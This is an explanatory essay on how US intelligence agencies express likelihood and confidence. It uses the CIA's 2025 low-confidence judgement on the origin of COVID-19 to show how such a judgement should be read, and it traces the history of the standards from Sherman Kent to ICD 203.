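# Confidence levels in intelligence assessments, and how to read a low-confidence judgement that changes under new leadership

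## What an intelligence assessment is and who stands behind it

An intelligence assessment is a written judgement by a government's intelligence analysts about something that nobody can establish directly, such as a foreign leader's intentions, the progress of a weapons programme or the origin of an epidemic. On 25 January 2025, for example, a spokesperson for the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) said that, based on the reporting it had, the agency considered a "research-related origin" more likely than a natural one for the virus that caused the COVID-19 pandemic, but had only "low confidence" in that judgement. A research-related origin means that the virus reached people through scientific work, for instance in a laboratory accident, while a natural origin means that people caught it from an animal. According to CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak*,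 the spokesperson added that both explanations remain plausible.

John Ratcliffe took the oath as CIA director under a new president, Donald Trump, two days before the agency said that COVID-19 was "more likely" to have come from a lab. KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab* reported that the agency had said for years that it could not reach a conclusion, so a reader could easily assume it had learned something new. The statement could also look like an admission that the people who had suspected a laboratory all along were right, or like a favour to the new leadership. Ratcliffe had called the lab leak "the only theory supported by science, intelligence, and common sense" in 2023, as Klepper (2025) recalled in *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*. In an interview published the day before the statement, he promised that the agency would "get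 off the sidelines", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *CIA says COVID 'more likely' to have leaked from lab*.

None of these readings fits the known facts neatly. The CIA had no new intelligence, and it had no earlier answer to correct because it had previously declined to choose. Ratcliffe ordered the analysis released, but his predecessor William Burns, President Joe Biden's appointee, had asked for it. To judge how much weight the sentence deserves, a reader has to know how agencies produce such judgements and who is involved.

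### From a question to a finished judgement

The CIA primer *The intelligence cycle* divides intelligence work into five steps: planning and direction, collection, processing, analysis and production, and dissemination. In practice the process is less orderly, and more people handle a contested judgement than the five steps suggest.

An intelligence assessment usually starts with a question from a policymaker. A president can ask the CIA for its own view, but more often wants to know what all the agencies think. That question goes to the National Intelligence Council (NIC), which writes joint assessments on the agencies' behalf. Gregory Treverton, who chaired the council from 2014 to 2017, writes in Defense One's *The director of national intelligence needs more than political loyalty* (2026) that in his last year it produced about 700 analyses, about 400 of them in answer to questions from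 the national security adviser or one of the adviser's deputies. The council's most formal product is the National Intelligence Estimate. Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* explains that before drafting begins, an intelligence officer writes the terms of reference, which set the key questions, drafting duties and timetable, and circulates them to the agencies for comment.

Intelligence assessments draw on information that officers collect secretly and from open sources such as foreign newspapers and magazines. This raw reporting can be an intercepted call, an informant's account, or a diplomat's cable about conditions in a laboratory.

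ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the US rules on analytic writing that officials call ICD 203, requires analysts to distinguish between underlying information, assumptions and judgements. An assumption is a supposition that frames an argument or bridges a gap in the information. A judgement is a conclusion that analysts draw from information and assumptions together. For example, a cable's description of careless safety practice at a laboratory is information. The supposition that an infected worker there could have passed the virus on without anybody recording it is an assumption, and the conclusion that an accident is more likely than infection from an animal is a judgement.

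A judgement can therefore change without new reporting. Analysts may weigh old reports differently, drop an assumption, or answer a question they had earlier declined to answer. The CIA's change was of this general kind, as CBS News reported fresh analyses of existing intelligence on the spread of the virus, its scientific properties and the work of China's virology laboratories. ICD 203 requires analysts to state whether a major judgement departs from earlier published analysis, and to explain how new information or different reasoning led them to it. The public sentence does not include that explanation, though the classified assessment may well do so.

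One lead author or several analysts from different agencies write the draft. Managers and senior colleagues then scrutinize it, and for a joint estimate the NIC usually reviews the text before the agencies see it. Some reviewers come from outside. Emails from July 2021, released by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026), show officials compiling a list of possible reviewers for that year's assessment of the origins of COVID-19. One official thought James Clapper, a former director of national intelligence, "probably too politically 'hot'", and someone replied with a promise to drop Clapper's name. The officials seem to have been trying to keep politics, or at least the appearance of politics, out of the review. Whoever picks the reviewers also has some say in what criticism a draft receives.

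During coordination, the NIC's officer for the region or subject convenes colleagues from the other agencies, and they argue until they settle on an answer, recording any remaining differences. Treverton says this can take a few hours, while a major estimate may take months. Kent (1975), the early CIA analyst most associated with national estimates, described much the same sequence half a century ago, from terms of reference through coordination and final clearance to a formal dissent.

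Good coordination depends on the participants' access to the evidence. CIA's *Tradecraft Review 2016 ICA on Election Interference* (2025) examined the joint assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US election. Some participants had seen intelligence that others had not, and the reviewers concluded that this contributed to disagreement on the most contentious judgement, that Russia's president had "aspired" to help Trump win. That judgement depended heavily on one highly classified CIA report.

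Finished assessments go to the officials who asked for them, and the most important material goes into the President's Daily Brief, which CIA analysts mostly write. The public sees very little of this. Leaders decide separately whether and when to declassify an assessment. In 2021 the president received the classified report on COVID-19's origins first. ODNI then published the key takeaways on 27 August and a declassified assessment on 29 October, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases declassified COVID-19 assessment*.

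The date a judgement is published is a poor guide to when analysts reached it, because years can pass in between. In May 2020 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a research centre of the US Energy Department, concluded that the conditions for an accidental release of a modified coronavirus had existed at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. This finding is relevant to whether an accident happened, but it does not show that one did. It became public only in June 2026, as U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* reported.

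### The agencies and the people who lead them

The United States has 18 intelligence agencies. Six bodies matter most for the COVID-19 dispute.

| Body | What it does | Who leads it |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Collects intelligence abroad and analyses reporting from all sources | A director whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Investigates crime and handles domestic intelligence and counter-espionage, within the Justice Department | A director whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, for a term of up to ten years |
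| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Studies foreign armed forces for the Pentagon | A serving military officer (a lieutenant general in early 2025) |
| Energy Department's intelligence office | Works on nuclear and scientific questions, with help from the department's national laboratories | An official who answers to the energy secretary, a member of the cabinet |
| ODNI | Coordinates the agencies, assembles their combined budget and sets the rules for analysis | The director of national intelligence, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms |
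| NIC | Writes joint assessments, within ODNI | A chair and members whom the director of national intelligence appoints |

Congress created the post of director of national intelligence in 2004, after the 9/11 Commission described how badly the agencies had shared information before the attacks. Until then, the CIA director had also loosely coordinated the other services. The new director took over that coordination but, as Treverton points out in Defense One, neither runs the agencies nor fully controls their budgets, and several of the largest belong to the Pentagon. A new director of national intelligence can therefore change what the NIC works on and what ODNI publishes far more easily than what FBI analysts believe. A new CIA director has much more direct influence over the CIA's own analysts.

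The heads of the CIA, the FBI and ODNI are political appointees. The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence in July 2026 by a party-line vote of 51 to 47 (ABC News, *Senate votes to confirm Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence*, 2026). The analysts are career staff, who normally stay in their posts when the government changes. Treverton wrote that he did not know the politics of the people who worked for him at the NIC, apart from a few close colleagues. He is a former insider defending his old institution, so his account is not conclusive, but it describes the norm that analysts profess.

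The two groups are not fully separate. The director picks the NIC's members, some of whom come from outside government, while their deputies are on loan from the agencies. In June 2026 the acting director, Bill Pulte, a housing official with no background in national security, removed about 50 career and political staff within days, according to *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By late July ODNI had little more than half the staff it had in January 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

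Those numbers need care because many of the people whom Pulte announced as fired had gone back to their home agencies, according to Lillis, Holmes and colleagues in *Trump's new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil*. They found broad agreement in both parties that the office had grown too large, but also quoted a US official who called the NIC "severely understaffed". Clayton has since asked some of the departed staff to return, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). Understaffing at the NIC makes disputed assessments harder to judge, because the NIC is the body that puts the agencies' views side by side.

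### The basic terms

*Likelihood* is how probable the analysts think a statement is, expressed in words such as "likely" or as a percentage range. A *confidence level* (high, moderate or low) is how much they trust the sources and reasoning behind the judgement. Low confidence means that the information is thin, questionable or conflicting, not that the analysts think the statement is probably false. According to the National Intelligence University, US estimates in the early 2000s, including the flawed 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, often gave confidence levels without clearly defining them.

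A *dissent* is one agency's recorded disagreement with a joint assessment. A *no-call position* is an agency's statement that it cannot choose between the competing explanations. The CIA held one on the origins of COVID-19 until January 2025. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Defense Intelligence Agency considered lab leak scenario in March 2020*, the DIA took one that month, formally assessing that the virus's origins "remain unknown" even though its analysts had already outlined a laboratory hypothesis in some detail. A no-call position may be the honest answer, but under ICD 203, analysts should also not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong. A director can therefore press analysts to choose an explanation without pressing for a particular one.

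An assessment is *politicised* when the policy preferences of leaders, managers or the analysts themselves shape its content, wording or release. Different political sides make this accusation. In June 2026 ODNI, then under Tulsi Gabbard, accused "politicized career leadership" at the agencies of helping to suppress the truth about COVID-19, according to The Washington Times (2026). A month later Democrats in the Senate feared that Clayton would bend intelligence to suit the president, because at his confirmation hearing he would say only that Biden had been "certified" as president after the 2020 election. Such an accusation is a reason to look for evidence, not evidence in itself. Analysts who think someone has distorted their work can complain to an ombuds at ODNI once they have tried their own agency's procedures, or if they doubt those would keep the matter confidential. Under ICD 203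 the ombuds reports to ODNI's deputy director for mission integration. The last person in that post, William Ruger, left during Pulte's cuts, according to Griffin's *Estimating the estimators*.

### An order of work

In January 2025, the CIA went from taking no position to making a low-confidence judgement, based on no new reporting. The importance of this change is best judged in stages. For example, it makes little sense to suspect influence before finding out whether anything besides the publication date changed.

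1. Decode the wording. Separate the likelihood from the confidence level, and check which explanations the analysts still regard as open.
2. Ask what the grade implies about the sources and the reasoning.
3. Establish what changed: the reporting, the analysts' reasoning, the question they had to answer, or only the decision to publish.
4. Compare other bodies that looked at the same problem, above all those that do not answer to the new leader.
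5. Look for influence. Find out who ordered the work, who reviewed it and who chose the moment of release.
6. Consult the record of earlier disputes, including those in which analysts held to a conclusion that their leaders disliked.
7. Do the sum. Estimate how probable the new judgement would be if the hypothesis were true and how probable if it were false. The first figure divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*, and a ratio close to one means that the announcement should hardly move the reader at all.

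## Reading the two scales: likelihood and confidence

A published judgement usually conveys both how probable something is and how good the grounds are for saying so. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has only glanced at it may both put the chance of heads at 50 per cent, but ten heads in a row should change the second person's mind far more than the first's. ICD 203 sets out the US rules for expressing both probability and confidence, and a reader who knows them can separate the two in most published judgements in a minute or two.

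### Seven steps of likelihood

ODNI gives analysts two sets of words for likelihood. It strongly encourages them not to mix the sets and requires a disclaimer if they do.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
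| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The likelihood bands are wide where many disputed questions fall. "Likely" covers 55 to 80 per cent, so two analysts who both choose the word can be as much as 25 points apart. An agency can raise its estimate from 57 to 78 per cent and publish the same word, or raise it from 54 to 56 and publish a different one, so a new word does not show how far the estimate has moved.

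Many words in published assessments are not on the likelihood scale. The National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), an estimate of that country's nuclear programme, includes a textbox on vocabulary titled "What We Mean When We Say". Analysts write "might" or "may" when they cannot assess the likelihood, generally because the relevant information is missing or sketchy. They write "we cannot rule out" when they think something is unlikely or even remote, but serious enough to mention. A news story that changes "cannot rule out" to "suspects" considerably overstates the likelihood.

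The statements on COVID-19 repeatedly use "plausible", which is not on the ODNI scale or defined in the council's textbox. Analysts who call an explanation plausible have not discarded it, but the word does not indicate how probable they think it is.

### Three grades of confidence

ICD 203 is much looser about confidence, and does not define high, moderate or low. According to ODNI, analysts' confidence in a judgement may rest on their understanding of the topic and on the logic and evidence behind the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the source material. Analysts should also name the causes of their uncertainty, such as the type, age and amount of information, gaps in knowledge or the nature of the issue, and explain how far the judgement depends on assumptions.

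The best-known definitions come from the council's textbox.

| Confidence level | What the council generally means by it |
|---|---|
| High | High-quality information supports the judgement, or the nature of the issue makes a solid judgement possible, or both. The judgement may still be wrong. |
| Moderate | The information is plausible and has credible sources, but its quality or corroboration is not good enough for a higher level. |
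| Low | The information's credibility or plausibility is questionable, or it is too fragmented or poorly corroborated for solid inferences, or the analysts have significant concerns about the sources. |

None of these definitions includes a probability. Analysts may assign low confidence for different reasons, such as a doubtful informant or a handful of reliable but disconnected reports, and readers cannot tell which from the label alone. Analysts can also assign high confidence without a remarkable secret source if the question is easy.

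Agencies can disagree about how much confidence a judgement deserves. For a National Intelligence Estimate, each agency's representatives assign a confidence level to every key judgement. In 2007 the agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. Because of gaps in the intelligence, the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire programme. Both accepted that some activities had stopped, but they differed from the others over how much the available information could support.

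### Taking a sentence apart

To avoid confusion, ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. In the Iran estimate, written before the rule, the agencies assessed "with low confidence that Iran probably has imported" some material usable in a nuclear weapon. A hurried reader blends "low" and "probably" into "perhaps".

A reader can keep the two scales separate by splitting the judgement into two sentences, "Iran has probably imported some of the material" and "The agencies have low confidence in that judgement." On today's scale, "probably" means a likelihood of 55 to 80 per cent, and "low" describes the information behind that figure.

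In the same estimate, the agencies also had moderate confidence that late 2009 was the earliest Iran could produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon, but they judged it very unlikely that Iran would be able to do so that soon. Anyone who took "moderate confidence" for a middling probability would have greatly overestimated the chance of Iran reaching that point by late 2009.

Judgements often state only a likelihood or only a confidence level. The estimate's main finding, that the weapons programme had stopped, has high confidence but no likelihood term. In *Looking at the Fine Print*, Wheaton used this estimate to argue that analysts need a shared vocabulary for likelihood. A reader cannot work out a missing likelihood from the confidence level. A flat statement presumably means that the analysts thought it more probable than not, and perhaps much more.

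Some combinations of likelihood and confidence do not make sense. A National Intelligence University paper, which ODNI (2024) released under the Freedom of Information Act, gives an example with two invented countries. Analysts could sensibly judge with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, but it would make no sense for them to judge that it will almost certainly invade and have low confidence in that judgement.

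"Almost certainly" leaves at most a 5 per cent chance of being mistaken, which is hard to reconcile with serious doubts about the evidence. Suppose the analysts would put the chance of invasion at 97 per cent if their main source were honest, and at 20 per cent if the source were inventing things. If they think honesty and invention equally probable, their estimate should be 0.5 × 97 + 0.5 × 20, or 58.5 per cent, which is only just "likely". Their doubts about the source should move the estimate back towards what they would have thought without it.

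The rule of thumb has an exception. Analysts with poor sources can still be almost certain that Sylvania will not invade tomorrow, because they know from general knowledge that countries seldom invade each other on any given day. Under the council's definitions, they could fairly call their confidence high, since the nature of the issue allows a solid judgement.

### The CIA's sentence

The CIA's January 2025 statement on the origin of the pandemic expresses both likelihood and confidence. CBS News quoted a spokesperson as saying that the agency "assesses with low confidence" that a research-related origin "is more likely than a natural origin". "More likely" ranks the two explanations, while "low confidence" gives the basis for that ranking a low grade.

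"More likely than" is not one of ODNI's likelihood terms. It ranks one explanation above another without giving the size of the gap. If a research-related origin and a natural origin are the only candidates, the phrase fits any probability above 50 per cent for research. In principle, that range runs from within the "roughly even chance" band to "almost certain". The threshold is lower if the analysts allow for other explanations. If they assign those 10 per cent, 46 per cent for research against 44 for a natural origin would be enough.

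Other parts of the statement narrow the range. The CIA continued to assess that both origins were plausible, and few people would call an explanation with a 3 per cent chance plausible. Low confidence also fits badly with an extreme probability, as it does for Sylvania. A reader could reasonably put the likelihood between just over 50 and perhaps 70 per cent. The agency gave no figure, so this range is a guess at what the analysts meant.

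Headlines changed the sentence in two ways. CBS News wrote that the virus "most likely originated from a lab leak". With only two possible origins, "more likely" and "most likely" mean the same thing, but "most likely" sounds much closer to "very likely". "Lab leak" may also be narrower than what the CIA meant. The US Intelligence Community's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021) counted an infection during animal sampling for research, which could happen in a cave, as a laboratory-associated incident. The spokesperson did not define "research-related", but the term seems to cover a similarly wide category.

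Strictly, the CIA broke no rule by combining the likelihood and confidence grades, because ICD 203 governs analytic products, not a spokesperson's statements to reporters. The classified assessment may keep the grades separate, use a proper likelihood term and list the causes of uncertainty. The public statement is a summary, possibly by someone who did not write the analysis, so its wording is not precise enough to interpret very closely.

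Formal intelligence products also often put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. In the 2021 assessment, released six years after ODNI adopted its rule against this, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council assessed "with low confidence" that the first infection was "most likely" natural. In the document's summary, most agencies assess with low confidence that the virus "probably" was not genetically engineered, while the body of the text gives the same low confidence but omits "probably". The combined wording in January 2025 therefore follows an old habit and is not a sign that anyone tampered with the text.

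When a judgement changes, ICD 203 requires analysts to explain what new information or reasoning led to the change. Under the same rule, they must also avoid stock phrases and alert readers to significant differences between agencies. The word "continues" in the CIA's public statement meets a small part of this requirement, because it shows that the agency had not changed its view that both origins were plausible.

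### How the agencies arrived at two scales

For a long time US analysts used only one scale. In March 1951 a national estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites as a "serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent what odds the phrase was meant to convey. Kent put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the questioner, who had assumed they were much lower.

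Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20-80 to 80-20, he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). They had spent months agreeing on sentences that they understood differently.

Kent drew up a chart with a colleague, Max Foster. They first attached numbers to 11 phrases, then saw that the distinctions were too fine for their evidence. Their next attempt started from the numbers and had five steps, which look similar to the nearest ICD 203 terms.

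| Kent's term | Kent's figure | Implied range | Nearest ICD 203 term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | 87–99% | Almost certain, 95–99% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% | Likely or probable, 55–80% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% | Roughly even chance, 45–55% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% | Unlikely, 20–45% |
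| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% | Almost no chance, 1–5% |

Kent used "probable" for somewhat higher odds than analysts do now. He also wanted "possible" to be used without adjectives, for important things whose odds nobody could estimate, which ruled out expressions such as "serious possibility" or "distinct possibility".

Kent soon dropped the idea of a vocabulary agreed by all the agencies. Some colleagues pinned the chart to their walls, others laughed, and a group whom Kent called the "poets" argued that it gave language a bogus precision. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's essay, supported Kent's worry, finding that intelligence people largely agreed on "probable" but disagreed about much else.

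Kent's essay opens with a briefing officer who describes an airfield from reconnaissance photographs. He says the runway is 10,000 feet long, which is close to a fact. He says the airfield is "almost certainly" military, and the circumstantial evidence is strong because only military aircraft are parked there. He also says the other country will "probably" extend the runway sooner or later, but he has hardly any evidence for this, only a sense of what would be logical. Today's analysts would want to attach low confidence to the runway forecast. Kent had noticed that some of the statements were better grounded than others, but the chart doesn't record this.

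Kent also described how officials pressed analysts for estimates on thin evidence. Analysts were not supposed to write that something was impossible to estimate. If they tried, officials asked what they were being paid for, or flattered them as the experts and threatened to take the question to people who knew less. Analysts then usually produced an estimate, with reservations. An agency's move from a no-call position to a low-confidence judgement may reflect similar pressure.

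The Pentagon made the first organised attempt to grade both likelihood and confidence. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how senior officials complained in the early 1970s that they could not tell how reliable the estimates they received were. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, was among the most persistent. Samuel Wilson, a general who became director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in 1976, wondered why analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters did. Wilson credited the idea of a trial to a predecessor, Daniel Graham, under whom the agency had printed Kent's table inside the cover of its estimates.

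In January 1976 the DIA began the trial in some of its reports, using essentially the modern pair of grades. A percentage gave the probability that a judgement was valid, and a letter gave the analyst's confidence in the source material: A for high, B for medium, C for low.

At the end of the trial the agency surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most of those who replied liked the percentages, which showed likelihood, and some found that they made briefings more credible. There was "little enthusiasm" for the letters, which showed confidence. With so few replies, the survey is weak evidence of what the whole audience thought, but the agency acted on it. From July 1976 it put percentages on all major judgements in one of its main series and dropped the letters.

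The percentages lasted until at least August 1977 and probably about two years longer. Marchio found no definitive reason why they ended. Ellsworth and Wilson had left by the late summer of 1977, and the White House committee that had pressed for better statements of uncertainty was gone too. Some analysts had feared that a number would make a hunch look more exact than it was. Don Mathis, who wrote such reports at the time, blamed insufficient training and the failure to track how often the judgements turned out right.

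The vocabulary stayed muddled over the following decades. In a 1982 note quoted by Marchio, an official recalled that Kent's chart had for a time been general guidance for people drafting estimates, but thought that the "poets" had since regained the upper hand. In 1984 an interagency committee on weapons and space systems produced a "Confidence Level Table" that, despite its name, matched likelihood words to ranges of probability. The confidence levels used in the early 2000s were undefined, including those in the failed October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons.

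That failure and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to pass the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act requires evaluations of whether analysts properly express "uncertainties or confidence" in their judgements, a phrase that does not make clear that likelihood and confidence are separate scales. The National Intelligence Council introduced its textbox in 2005. The director of national intelligence issued the first ICD 203 on 21 June 2007, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*. The directive required analysts to state their level of confidence and its basis but did not define the levels, so each agency wrote its own guidance.

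Readers remained confused, and senior officials complained about sentences that gave both a probability and a confidence level. In June 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance that defined probability as the chance that an event would occur and confidence as the analysts' conviction in the judgement, which mainly reflected their trust in the sources. It required the council's products and the President's Daily Brief to state the two separately, but other offices could still decide whether to use confidence levels at all.

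The January 2015 revision of ICD 203 extended the separation of likelihood and confidence to every agency and set out the seven likelihood bands. Later amendments have covered matters such as the ombuds and annual training. The wording of the likelihood scale, and of the rule against combining likelihood and confidence in one sentence, has not changed.

### Why two "moderate" judgements may not match

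The revision did not settle the argument. A sceptical National Intelligence University paper, written from inside the system and based on information collected up to April 2019, reports that most agencies agreed on three confidence levels but disagreed on the criteria. All of them put the quality of the sources first. Some also weighed the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question and the chance that an adversary was deceiving them.

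Two agencies with identical evidence could grade it differently. In the 2021 assessment of COVID-19's origins, one agency judged with moderate confidence that the outbreak began with a laboratory incident, while the agencies that favoured a natural origin held that view with low confidence. The first agency may have had better grounds, or it may have applied a looser standard. The published grades don't show which, but the agencies said their differences came largely from how they weighed intelligence reporting, scientific publications and the gaps in both.

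The university's paper also describes what "appears to be a default to 'moderate'" in most products. It gives no count, so this is an informed impression. If it is right, analysts sometimes choose "moderate" out of habit, while "low" is more often a deliberate choice, so a reader may learn more from a "low" than from a "moderate".

Their deeper complaint is that the same factors lie behind both the likelihood and the confidence level. Poor sources should already have made the analysts less sure that Sylvania will invade, so adding a low confidence level may count the same weakness twice. Soon after the Iran estimate, Arms Control Wonk (2008), a blog on nuclear policy, had also expressed doubt that confidence levels were independent of the likelihood terms.

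The objection shows that likelihood and confidence can't be combined in every possible way, but a separate confidence grade is still useful. The coin tosser and the glancer both put the likelihood at 50 per cent, and it helps to know which of them is making the judgement.

The paper presented four options and invited readers to vote on them in a short survey. The agencies could *reinforce* the present system with clear, common criteria, ideally after a trial that was allowed to fail. They could *refine* it by rebuilding its conceptual basis, because analysts had borrowed the idea of confidence levels from statistics, where formulas support it, and applied it to judgements that have no such formulas. They could *replace* confidence levels with some other way of conveying uncertainty, or they could *do nothing*. The fourth option has prevailed in ICD 203.

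### Britain and other allies

Britain's system also grew out of the intelligence failure over Iraq. After the 2004 Butler report on prewar intelligence, the government created a Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. By 2018 that office had agreed common standards with about a dozen organisations and roughly 1,200 analysts, according to CENTRA Technology's conference report *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2020). Boards of senior analysts review finished assessments against the standards.

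British analysts state likelihood with a "probability yardstick". Like the US scale, it has seven bands, but the gaps between the British bands discourage arguments over whether something is at 54 or 56 per cent. "Likely or probable" covers about 55 to 75 per cent, a slightly narrower range than in the United States. The band just below even, about 40 to 50 per cent, is called "realistic possibility". Kent wanted to abolish phrases like this, although here it has a numerical range. An American analyst would call much of that range "unlikely", so the same estimate can sound quite different in the two countries.

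British analysts can add a separate confidence rating of high, moderate or low, and a reader can distinguish likelihood from confidence in their judgements in the same way. Australia's Office of National Intelligence has adopted much of the US framework in its own wording. It also checks after a year whether its key judgements still hold, which addresses Mathis's complaint about the lack of follow-up.

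An older system grades individual reports instead of conclusions. Kent described it as standard among military attachés. Each report gets a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for its content, such as A-2, C-3 or F-6. A 1 means other reliable sources confirm the information, a 2 means "probably true", a 5 means "probably false", and a 6 means nobody can judge it. Kent disliked the 3, "possibly true", because it put "possible" in the middle of a scale of odds. NATO forces still use a version of the system.

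This grading is easy to confuse with the confidence level, but one can be high while the other is low. A judgement may rest on several B-2 reports, each fairly good, and still deserve low confidence because the reports conflict or because none of them addresses the question directly.

*From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* (Jackisch, 2026), a preprint from the methodology lab of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, proposes a way to use confidence in setting a probability. The analyst starts with the base rate, meaning how often the event has happened in comparable cases, then proposes a different probability based on the details of the case. The confidence level determines how far the final figure may move from the base rate towards the analyst's own. Confidence depends on the quantity and quality of the evidence, the analyst's expertise and how predictable such events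 are. A low-confidence judgement would therefore stay close to the base rate, however persuasive the analyst's reasoning about the case.

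## What "low confidence" says about the evidence, and what it leaves out

An agency that reports low confidence in a judgement tells readers that the basis for it is weak, but not why. Suppose analysts think that a foreign laboratory is probably working on a banned pathogen. They could have low confidence in that judgement for at least five reasons.

| Reason for the low grade | What the analysts might have | What could change their estimate |
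|---|---|---|
| Few sources | One reliable informant, who has been inside the building once | A second visitor |
| Doubtful sources | Several reports, all from a defector who wants asylum | A check on something else the defector claimed |
| Conflicting reports | A technician who describes the work and an equally well-placed colleague who denies it | A reason to think one of them is mistaken |
| Heavy reliance on assumptions | Orders for equipment that also has civilian uses, and a belief that the government would not spend so much on vaccines | Information on how the government sets its health budget |
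| A hard question | Good reporting on the building, but leaders who have not decided what to do with it | Perhaps nothing, until the leaders decide |

A reader should react differently to each of these cases. If the analysts have one honest informant, their judgement rests on little evidence, but a second visit may well support it. If everything comes from the defector, proof of one lie could discredit the whole judgement. No spy can report a decision that the leaders haven't made yet, so a judgement about it may stay at low confidence for years, however much the agency collects.

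ICD 203 requires analysts to name the causes of their uncertainty. According to the National Intelligence University paper released by ODNI, the directive's first version, in 2007, also asked them to identify, where appropriate, indicators that would raise or lower their confidence. A reader of a full assessment should therefore be able to work out why its confidence is low.

The public cannot tell from the CIA's brief statement on the origin of COVID-19 why the agency's confidence was low. Science Feedback's fact-checking article *Did the CIA conclude that SARS-CoV-2 came from a Chinese lab?* attributes the lack of clear answers to the absence of patient and animal specimens from the first days of the pandemic. The low confidence may reflect that gap, but the analysts may also have distrusted particular informants or disagreed among themselves.

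### Three components of confidence

In an internal discussion in 2012–13, one US analyst suspected that colleagues were using a single scale to express ideas that needed at least two. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) argue for three. An analyst who says "60 per cent" may also think that 50 or 70 would be a reasonable estimate from the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser call this second-order uncertainty, meaning how much credibility the analyst gives to each possible probability, and each of their three components describes a different aspect of it.

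*Reliability of available evidence* is the extent to which a judgement rests on knowledge of the case rather than on what the analyst believed beforehand. A doctor can tell a patient that she almost certainly does not have a rare disease simply because hardly anyone has it. After many tests the doctor might give the same probability, but it would now be based on her results rather than the general rate. The number of sources is only a rough guide to reliability, because one decisive source can be enough.

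The *range of reasonable opinion* is how widely informed people could differ after looking at the same material. It can be wide even when the evidence is good. For example, climate scientists run detailed simulations that leave little room for personal hunches, but different models and data sets give substantially different results. The range can also be narrow when the evidence is poor, if the analysts all share a strong prior belief.

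*Responsiveness to new information* is how much the analysts expect their estimate to change if they keep working, given the time and money available. Friedman and Zeckhauser use the example of a war between the United States and China by 2030. Any estimate of its likelihood is largely speculative, and sensible people will disagree about it, but another month of study would probably change few minds. Such a judgement deserves low confidence by the first two measures but is quite firm by the third.

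The five reasons for a low grade correspond loosely to these components. Few sources, doubtful sources and heavy assumptions all reduce reliability. Conflicting reports widen the range of opinion. A hard question usually has both effects, and further work on it is often unlikely to help.

Friedman and Zeckhauser do not claim that their list is complete. They knew of no case in which officials had discussed all three components together, which is a fair reason to doubt that agencies will adopt the list soon. Readers can still use it to ask better questions about a published confidence level.

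### Two judgements of 60 per cent

Two analysts can give the same probability based on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose each puts the chance that a suspect firm's next shipment will contain banned parts at 60 per cent. One has records of three earlier shipments, two of which contained them, while the other has records of 98, of which 59 did.

Statisticians often describe beliefs about an unknown rate with a *Beta distribution*, written Beta(*a*, *b*). It gives each possible rate *p* a weight proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1−*p*)^(*b*−1). Its average, *a*/(*a*+*b*), is the estimate for the next shipment. Under Beta(1, 1), every rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally credible. Starting there, the analyst adds 1 to *a* for each shipment with banned parts and 1 to *b* for each one without. Three records give Beta(3, 2), and 98 give Beta(60, 40).

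| | Three records: Beta(3, 2) | 98 records: Beta(60, 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the next shipment | 3/5 = 60% | 60/100 = 60% |
| Standard deviation (typical spread) around the estimate | 20 points | About 5 points |
| Chance that the firm's true rate is below half | About 31% | About 2% |
| Estimate after one more shipment with banned parts | 4/6 = 66.7% | 61/101 = 60.4% |
| Estimate after one more shipment without them | 3/6 = 50% | 60/101 = 59.4% |

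One more supporting shipment raises the estimate of the analyst with three records by almost seven percentage points, but raises the estimate of the analyst with 98 records by less than half a point. The analyst with 98 records would need 20 supporting shipments in a row to reach 66.7 per cent.

A low-confidence judgement should therefore change easily. If an agency shifts its estimate by five or ten percentage points, a single new report or a second look at an old one may explain the change. The same shift in a high-confidence judgement needs substantial evidence, and a reader should expect the agency to have it.

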